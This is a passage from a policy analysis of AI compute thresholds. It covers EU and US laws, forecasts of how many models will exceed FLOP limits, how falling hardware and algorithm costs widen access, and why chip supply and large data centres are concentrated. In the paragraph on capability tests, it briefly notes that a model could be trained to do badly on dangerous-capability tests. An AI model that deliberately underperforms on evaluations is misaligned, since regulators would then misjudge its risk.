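| Leading AI supercomputers | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Computation used to train the largest models | 9.9 | 6.2 |

Chips therefore became about 7.5 times as fast between the proposal and its application, and the largest training runs grew roughly a thousandfold. Most of this growth happened before the threshold existed, so it did not make the threshold outdated. The slow procedure even helped, since a law passed in 2022 would probably not have covered the models that now matter most.

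At these rates, chips became 3.5 times as fast during the second period, between the agreement and the first possible fine, while the largest training runs grew about 70-fold. Faster chips account for less than a third of that growth, measured in doublings, so the threshold went out of date mainly because developers bought more chips and trained for longer. At its peak rate, the largest data centre of November 2026 could perform 10^25 operations in about an hour and 10^26 in a little over nine hours, though real training runs would take several times as long.

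### How many models are covered

Only four known models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Epoch AI lists 33 such models up to mid-2025 and another 22 that might have passed it. Two of the 33 had probably passed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

These numbers are uncertain because most developers do not publish their training computation. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator can demand the true figure but has few ways to check it. Ansari (2026) observed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify what developers report.

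The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator deals with companies, so its workload grows more slowly than the number of models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, fitted a statistical model to data from 2017 to 2023 and projected it to 2028. It predicted 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, when the actual count was 24. The table gives their median forecasts for later years, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

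| End of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and produced a similar estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. It projected 235 by 2030, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The scenarios differ mainly in how much developers invest and how many of them stay near the frontier.

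The totals rise quickly, but not exponentially, and the reason lies in how developers divide their computing power. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times as large as others receive, taken together, about ten times as much training computation. Each tenfold band of model size therefore holds roughly the same number of models, about 15 a year. If the largest training run uses M FLOP and the threshold is L, the number of new models above the threshold each year is about

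n = 15 × log10(M/L)

Kumar and Manning assumed that the computing power used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year. If M grows at the same rate, log10(M/L) rises by 0.61 a year, and each year has about nine more new models than the year before. Their medians fit this well, as they imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

Exponential growth in computation thus raises the number of new models per year by a roughly constant amount annually. An agency could plan for that if its budget rose too. The formula probably underestimates the number of new models when a threshold is far below the frontier, because both forecasts rely on a database of notable models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The constant of 15 could also rise if cheaper hardware brings in more developers.

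The totals also differ from the number of models under legal duties. They include models offered only in China and models released before the EU's duties began. They leave out companies that modify someone else's model so heavily that the duties may apply to them too.

### Short-sighted rule or first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are short-sighted and unlikely to reduce risk, mainly because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods allow small models to outperform large ones. Developers can also improve a model after training, for example by using more computation for each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

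One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B of 2024, which outperformed Falcon 180B of 2023 with less than a twentieth of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The difference in training computation is smaller, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the roughly 4 × 10^24 that Falcon 180B took. That is still a large change within a year, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for it.

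Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They agree that training computation is a crude proxy for risk. They would use it to pick out, from thousands of models, the few that deserve a closer look, and then rely on tests of those models to decide which safety measures a developer must take. The EU's law roughly follows this pattern, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

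They argue that training computation makes a good first filter because no other measure combines its advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out the hardware can confirm it without seeing the model. A developer that uses less computation to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Models that take more computation also cost more to train, so the threshold mostly exempts small companies. Capability tests track risk more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

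This answers the objection that computation is a poor measure of risk, since a filter can be crude if a better test follows. It does not fully answer the objection that thresholds are short-sighted. Over time, a fixed threshold tends to catch more harmless models, because training runs grow and ordinary models cross it. It also tends to miss more dangerous ones, because better methods mean that more capable models can stay below it.

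Heim and Koessler accept this and say that regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. On Hooker's side, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP. The two sides still disagree about whether a threshold is worth having if governments do not update it. The EU had left its threshold unchanged for more than two and a half years when its enforcement powers began, so the defence of thresholds as a filter depends on updates that the EU has yet to make.

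Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the original training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation and at most about 14% in a large model. That advice is now dated, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning after the original run. California's wording includes all of this computation, so it fits current practice better.

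### What better hardware changes

Heim and Koessler give reasons to update a threshold in either direction. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, because a given number of FLOP then produces a more capable model. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is any improvement in society's defences, for instance if AI turns out to help defenders of computer networks more than attackers.

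The AI Act directs the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" as well, which Heim and Koessler suspect reflects a misunderstanding. The threshold is measured in operations, not chips, hours or dollars. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs less and finishes sooner on the chips of 2026 than on those of 2023, but it performs the same amount of computation and produces a model of the same capability. More efficient hardware therefore lets more developers afford to train a model at the threshold, but it doesn't change the risk from such a model.

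In this respect the AI thresholds are better designed than the old MTOPS limits, which applied to the speed of a machine. A FLOP threshold applies to the amount of computation in a task, which a faster chip does not increase.

The number of developers still matters to regulators, and it grows at a different rate from the largest training runs. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, a developer with a fixed budget that could just afford 10^25 FLOP in 2023 will be able to afford 10^26 FLOP in 2029. The largest training runs, which grow fivefold a year, take less than a year and a half to grow tenfold. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would thus exempt developers with fixed budgets for nearly six years, but the largest training runs would exceed it again far sooner.

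Heim and Koessler warn that a government that raises its threshold only to spare smaller developers accepts more risk, because the models it stops scrutinizing are no safer than before. Their point about hardware holds for each model individually but not for the total risk. If 50 developers can train a model that only five could train before, the chance that one of them is careless goes up. Cheaper hardware also lets more people run a given model, and run it for longer on each problem.

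### Keeping a number current

A legislature can let officials change a threshold without passing a new law. The AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states then have at least three months to object.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act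 secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

Delegated power makes the law somewhat less predictable for developers, because a company that starts a two-year data centre project cannot know which threshold will apply when it finishes. This matters little if everyone expects the threshold to rise, since a rise only removes duties. It would matter much more if the Commission lowered the threshold to account for better training methods. Officials with this power also attract lobbying, as happened with the supercomputer limits.

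From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. Amendments that a California State Assembly committee proposed in 2024 to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency, rather than the legislature, update the definition from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill. New York's approach falls somewhere between these two. Its amended law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

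Under California's system, developers know when a change might come and can rely on the current threshold until a new statute passes. But the threshold is likely to lag behind the technology, to the public's disadvantage. The first recommendation is due 15 months after the law's enactment, enough time for the largest training runs to grow more than sevenfold. The legislature may then need most of another year to act on it.

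Neither arrangement specifies how large a change should be. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, about as many as were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the same two-year gap recurs in their forecasts for 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore offset about two years of growth in the number of models above it.

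A law could avoid repeated decisions about the threshold by tying it to the largest model. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. They forecast that the number of new models covered would stay at 14 to 16 a year, which would almost completely solve the regulator's workload problem. However, a developer's duties would then depend on what its competitors had trained, which they may keep secret. To limit the uncertainty, the regulator could fix the reference model at the start of each quarter. The largest training runs grow about 1.5-fold in three months, so a developer would usually know whether the rule covered its model, unless the model was close to the threshold.

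A relative threshold also stops covering models that have not become any safer. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after a competitor trains one with 10^28. Keeping the number of covered models steady is the right goal only if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for example because nobody has yet seen what such models can do. California law also weighs against a relative threshold, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify.

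Lawmakers could instead write a fixed growth rate into the statute, such as a fourfold increase in the threshold each year. Developers could then calculate the threshold for any future date. But a growth rate is a forecast, and the supercomputer limits show how badly such forecasts can fail. If the statute assumed that training runs would grow fourfold a year and they grew fivefold, the threshold would be too low by a factor of about three after five years.

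Capability tests are the remaining way to keep a law current, and they are the most closely tied to the harm the law is meant to prevent. The EU already uses related criteria. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on grounds such as its capabilities or its number of business users. However, tests provide the least certainty. A developer learns the result only after it has paid for the training run, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the score. A developer could also choose favourable tests or train its model to do badly on them, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want tests to follow a compute threshold, not replace it.

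As hardware gets cheaper, more small developers will pass 10^26 operations, but California and New York will still impose their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This revenue test keeps the number of closely supervised companies low without any change to the compute threshold. It also gives a small company with a dangerous model lighter duties than a large company with the same model. The California legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be necessary.

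## How falling costs widen the circle of people to be governed

The faster the cost of a given capability falls, the sooner a small company could train a model that worries a regulator. The cost falls because a dollar buys more computation each year and because developers keep finding methods that need less computation for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines these improvements into one measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training, and works out what happens to rich and poor developers as that measure rises.

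The cost of training a program to a given level of performance can fall steeply. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic matched its performance for a tenth of the price.

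### Access and performance

In this model, a budget of i dollars buys b operations, and b operations produce an AI model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h depends on the hardware on sale, and f_a on the methods in use. As hardware and methods improve, the same budget buys higher performance every year, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the performance effect. The same performance also needs a smaller budget every year, which they call the access effect.

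They imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a company that spends heavily to stay at the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability, X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large company has capabilities that the other two lack.

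As computing costs fall, a government that wants to keep a given capability in responsible hands has to deal with more people each year, and eventually with people it has never heard of. If it worries mainly about the newest capabilities, it can keep dealing with a few large companies.

In practice those companies have a firmer lead than in the simple model, because they also raise their budgets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, calculates that the largest models of 2030 could take about 3,000 times as much training computation as those of early 2026 if recent growth continues. Large developers also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023, so its competitors had to rediscover its methods or hire people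 who knew them.

Large companies' lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer produces a noticeably better program. Other capabilities never needed a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, so governments cannot count on every dangerous capability appearing first at a large company.

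### From $140 million to $1 million

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

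Now suppose that a small developer has $1 million. If price-performance rises by a factor of h each year, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a, the developer can afford the capability of that run after t years, where

t = ln 140 / (ln h + ln a)

If hardware keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year and methods don't change, t is 4.94 / 0.40, or about 12 years. If methods also improve threefold a year, t is 4.94 / 1.50, or 3.3 years.

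After 12 years of better hardware alone, the developer performs all 10^26 operations and crosses the threshold. After 3.3 years of better hardware and methods, it performs only about 2.7 × 10^24, because the new methods make the rest unnecessary. That puts the model below all three laws' fixed thresholds, including the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The table gives the number of years for other rates. The lowest hardware rate, 1.3 times a year, comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and is close to the long-run trend. The highest, a doubling every year, is slightly above the pace since mid-2024.

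| Yearly improvement in methods | Price-performance grows 1.3× a year | 1.49× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 years | 12.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 2× | 5.2 years | 4.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 3× | 3.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 6× | 2.4 years | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 10× | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

Hardware's share of the fall in cost is ln h / (ln h + ln a), where h and a are the factors by which hardware and software methods improve each year. At the central rates of 1.49 and 3, hardware accounts for 27% of the fall and software for the rest. Hardware's share drops to 10% at the slowest hardware rate and the fastest improvement in methods, and it reaches half only if hardware doubles every year and methods improve no more than twofold. If only hardware improved, at its central rate, governments would have more than a decade before a $1 million developer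 could match today's $140 million run. Once methods improve threefold a year or faster, the hardware rate changes that time by less than a year.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, which is the rate that matters most here. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 estimate of two to six times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at models that matched an earlier model's capability with less computation than any before them. Its estimates of the yearly reduction in computation range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method unreliable because so few models qualify.

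The estimates differ partly because a method's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) replaced newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The researchers judged from other studies that improvements they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. The total gain for small models is therefore less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

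Most of the missing gains appeared only in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation, and to reach a higher level, a twenty-ninth. A later change in how developers divided computation between larger models and more training data also helped mainly in larger runs. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the researchers' models had fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023.

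If they are right, better methods have helped large developers more than small ones, and past rates overstate how quickly someone with $1 million can catch up. Some apparent progress in software would also come from growth in computation, since each year's larger runs gain more from the same invention. Hardware and spending would then account for more than the quarter that the simple calculation attributes to hardware.

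The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, points the other way. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Over roughly two years, that is nearly sixfold a year. The contest probably exaggerates general progress, because the task never changes and participants can tune everything to it. Because it measures time rather than operations, keeping the chips busier also improves the result.

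Improvements like those in the contest can also take little money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated very roughly that each 1% gain in speed had cost $2,500 in labour. At that price, the whole 33-fold gain would have cost less than $1 million. A government that can watch for a billion-dollar data centre will still have trouble detecting a better training method.

Other estimates differ because they measure the cost of using a model rather than training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and late 2025, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers caused some of this fall. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open models, which sell at close to cost because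 any company can run them. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

Prices also fell faster for better models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the overall fall at about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

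Despite these falling prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests on new models had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Only people content with last year's capability saved a great deal.

### Faster gains in 2026

The rate of improvement may have risen recently. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. On this measure, called log-perplexity or loss, lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal within months. METR's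 *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

This does not mean that methods now improve seven times faster. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how progress was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

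Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress before 2026. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with the company's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

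Future improvements could spread quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a developer can use a new method in its next training run, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. Much of the work of developing new methods is ordinary research and programming, which AI may automate relatively early. Developers who keep such methods secret will benefit from them first, so the performance effect may come well before the access effect.

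### The 2024 forecast

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that US regulators approve the most powerful AI models before release, much as they certify new types of aircraft. Training a model with the capabilities that 10^26 FLOP could provide in 2024 would have cost more than $150 million that year. The paper cited a forecast by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security that this cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030.

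The arithmetic is consistent with the trends that *Certified Safe* cites. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months and price-performance doubles every two years, the cost of that performance falls by a factor of four each year. A cost of $150 million in mid-2024 would fall to $1 million in early 2028 and $100,000 in late 2029.

On that path, the cost would be about $5 million by December 2026. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this forecast, but the computation needed has clearly fallen. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, probably took more than 10^26, yet Anthropic's newer models are generally more capable. This supports the direction of the forecast, though it does not show that anyone could build such a model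 for $5 million. It also means most new models from a leading developer fall below California's threshold.

*Certified Safe* concluded from the forecast that a regulator would have to raise its threshold or end up regulating anyone with a few AI chips. This confuses the cost of a capability with the cost of a fixed amount of computation. At the hardware rate behind the forecast, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would still cost nearly $40 million in 2028. A developer with $100,000 at the end of 2029 could afford about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. The owners of a few chips would therefore add to the regulator's workload only if it lowered the threshold to cover them.

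*Certified Safe* recognises that dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold, and it treats this as one of the hardest problems for its scheme. It expresses much less concern about the number of companies at the frontier, citing predictions that a single training run will cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. Few companies can pay that much, so a regulator concerned only with the largest runs would have few applicants to examine.

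### Is an old capability still dangerous?

The access effect matters more if a capability stays dangerous after better models appear. One view is that danger depends on a model's absolute capability, so a model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous however good other models become. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak model, for which even a much stronger model may not find a cure. They raise the same concern about models that nobody can control. A responsible company may refuse to deploy such a model, but others will be able to build it once the cost has fallen.

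On this view, every additional developer adds to the danger. If each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5% with five developers (1 − 0.99^5) and about 39% with 50. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government may care more about how many people have a capability than about who had it first.

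A government that accepts this view needs a limit on capability itself, because a fixed limit on computation permits more capable models every year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar limit in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed them until they could better monitor their models' behaviour. A perplexity limit would not loosen as methods improved, but Kaplan objected that it would restrict the wrong models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's index and o3 scored 149. Such an agreement would also bind only the developers who joined it, while the access effect would keep bringing in others.

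The opposing view is that a capability is dangerous when it is ahead of everyone's defences. The history of encryption supports this view. Finding a 56-bit key is far cheaper today than it was in 1998, but it threatens few people because those who need security have moved to longer keys. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that software is more secure than it was 20 years ago, even though more people than ever are looking for flaws in it. He expects Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gives companies early access to its Mythos model, to let them find and repair hidden flaws before attackers have an equally good model.

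If that is right, governments should concentrate on the leading developers, who meet each new danger first and have the best tools against it. The delay before wide access is then time to prepare. If a capability first appears in a run costing L dollars, it comes within reach of a developer with B dollars after

t = ln(L/B) / (ln h + ln a)

This is the earlier formula with L/B in place of 140. Better hardware and methods shorten the delay, but higher spending at the frontier lengthens it by raising L while B stays the same. If leading developers raise their spending 1.9-fold a year, the rate at which the hardware cost of leading systems has grown, then at the central rates each year's new capabilities would take about five months longer to reach a $1 million developer than the previous year's. Exponential growth in spending therefore gives a government more time, although growth in efficiency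 offsets part of that gain.

The delay is often much shorter, because people do not have to train a model to use one. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall it. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier, so frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available soon. Competitors can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a leading one, a technique called distillation. Patel guesses that a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, might be enough to copy a frontier model's abilities. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $25 million. Spies or criminals could also steal a model's parameters and pay nothing for training.

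Whether a year is long enough depends on the defence. A software company can write a patch within days, though its customers may take months to install it. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government networks takes years. In December 2026, after AI companies had found new weaknesses in cryptography, the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic urged a rapid move to methods that can withstand quantum computers, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #197*. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had restricted access to their findings. They could do this because they were ahead of other developers; secrecy would protect nobody if many others could already find the same weaknesses. Even so, other developers may catch up before the new encryption is in place.

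The relative view is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons, since a better model can help repair software but may not produce a vaccine in time. For capabilities that favour the attacker, waiting for defences to improve is risky, and the period before wide access is better used to control something else that an attacker needs. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Similarly, by the 1990s, export limits on supercomputers could no longer stop a country from designing a simple nuclear bomb, but it still needed enriched uranium or plutonium to build one.

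## Why the fastest hardware comes from few factories and sits in few places

Enriched uranium is easier to control than a bomb design because few organisations can make it and their plants are hard to hide. The main argument that growth helps regulators is that the fastest computing hardware now shares both traits. Only three companies make leading-edge chips, and the largest computing sites are hard to hide because they can draw more electricity than a large city.

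### Costlier factories, fewer makers

Each generation of chips has finer features than the last, and printing them takes more precise and more expensive machines. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) puts the cost of an advanced factory at more than $10 billion. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) puts it at up to $20 billion, including the research needed to develop the manufacturing process. Each of the newest lithography machines, which project a chip's pattern onto silicon, costs more than $400 million, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre.

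The cost of a chip factory grows 19% a year, doubling every four years. Transistor counts double every two years, so they quadruple each time the cost of a factory doubles, and building factories has stayed worthwhile. But a company has to pay for a factory before it can sell any chips from it, and fewer companies can afford to. According to *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else's chips*, a news article written a few years after chipmakers adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, there were more than 20 competitors at the leading edge in 2001 and only two when the article was written.

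The number has since risen to three. Intel and Samsung released chips of the newest generation, called 2-nanometre, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, earned its first revenue from that generation a quarter later.

Few companies can keep up because few have enough revenue to keep building new factories. TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on factories and equipment. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). At that rate, it could pay for a $20 billion factory every three to five months. Samsung's contract chipmaking business had revenue of $3.26 billion in the same quarter and would need three to five years at the same rate of spending. Samsung can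 keep competing partly because it can also use its profits from memory chips.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Other steps in making an AI chip are at least as concentrated. RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) describes the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The table's Nvidia entry comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates.

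| Step | Share of the market | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 2026 |
| Contract chipmaking, old and new generations | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| AI chip design, by computing power | Nvidia more than 60%, Google and Amazon most of the rest | January 2026 |

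TSMC's 72.5% share understates its position in AI, because the figure includes simple chips that many factories can make. Nvidia's share depends on which chips are counted. Gizmodo reports that other companies have only 10% of the market for AI graphics processors, but that figure excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are not graphics processors.

In the 1990s, by contrast, export-controlled computers increasingly used the same processors as office computers, so a strict limit would have covered both. AI hardware still shares one input with consumer electronics, the silicon wafers on which the most advanced processors are made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of those wafers in 2024 and 2025, while makers of phones, personal computers and other devices took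 most of the rest.

The same four designers took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. They also took 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory on one base. Few other products need either, so a government could restrict both without restricting phones. Officials in the 1990s did not have that option. Such a rule would not cover consumer graphics cards, which can run models not far behind the frontier, because they use ordinary memory.

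### Four properties and four tasks

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and people that AI also needs, because it is quantifiable, detectable and excludable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Each of these four properties helps with one of the tasks of a control: defining what the rule covers, finding it, attributing it to someone and enforcing the rule.

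Lawmakers can define a rule more easily when they can measure what it covers. Anyone can count chips and measure their speed, memory and rate of data exchange, but there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. A rule can still use the wrong measure, as the MTOPS limits showed.

Regulators can find large amounts of compute because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, along with the cooling and electricity to run them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in 2023 had a capacity above 100 megawatts, the scale used to train GPT-4.

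A concentrated supply chain helps with attribution because a few sellers hold records of who bought the chips. The paper discusses an international registry that would track each chip after the sale. The hardware itself helps less with attribution than with the other three tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the first buyer is often a company that assembles servers and resells them. The eventual owner may then rent the chips to someone else.

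Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one person's work is also unavailable to everyone else, whereas any number of people can use copies of an algorithm at once. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. But because the holder controls the chip, a government that wants to enforce rules on its use needs the holder's cooperation or the power to compel it.

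Growth strengthens two of the four properties. It concentrates supply by making factories more expensive, and it makes computing easier to detect by making the largest sites bigger. It does not strengthen the other two, since chips could be counted and unplugged long before they became fast.

### Sites that draw as much power as a city

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a power capacity of 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 for the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is accurate enough to show the scale of these sites but not to rank them exactly.

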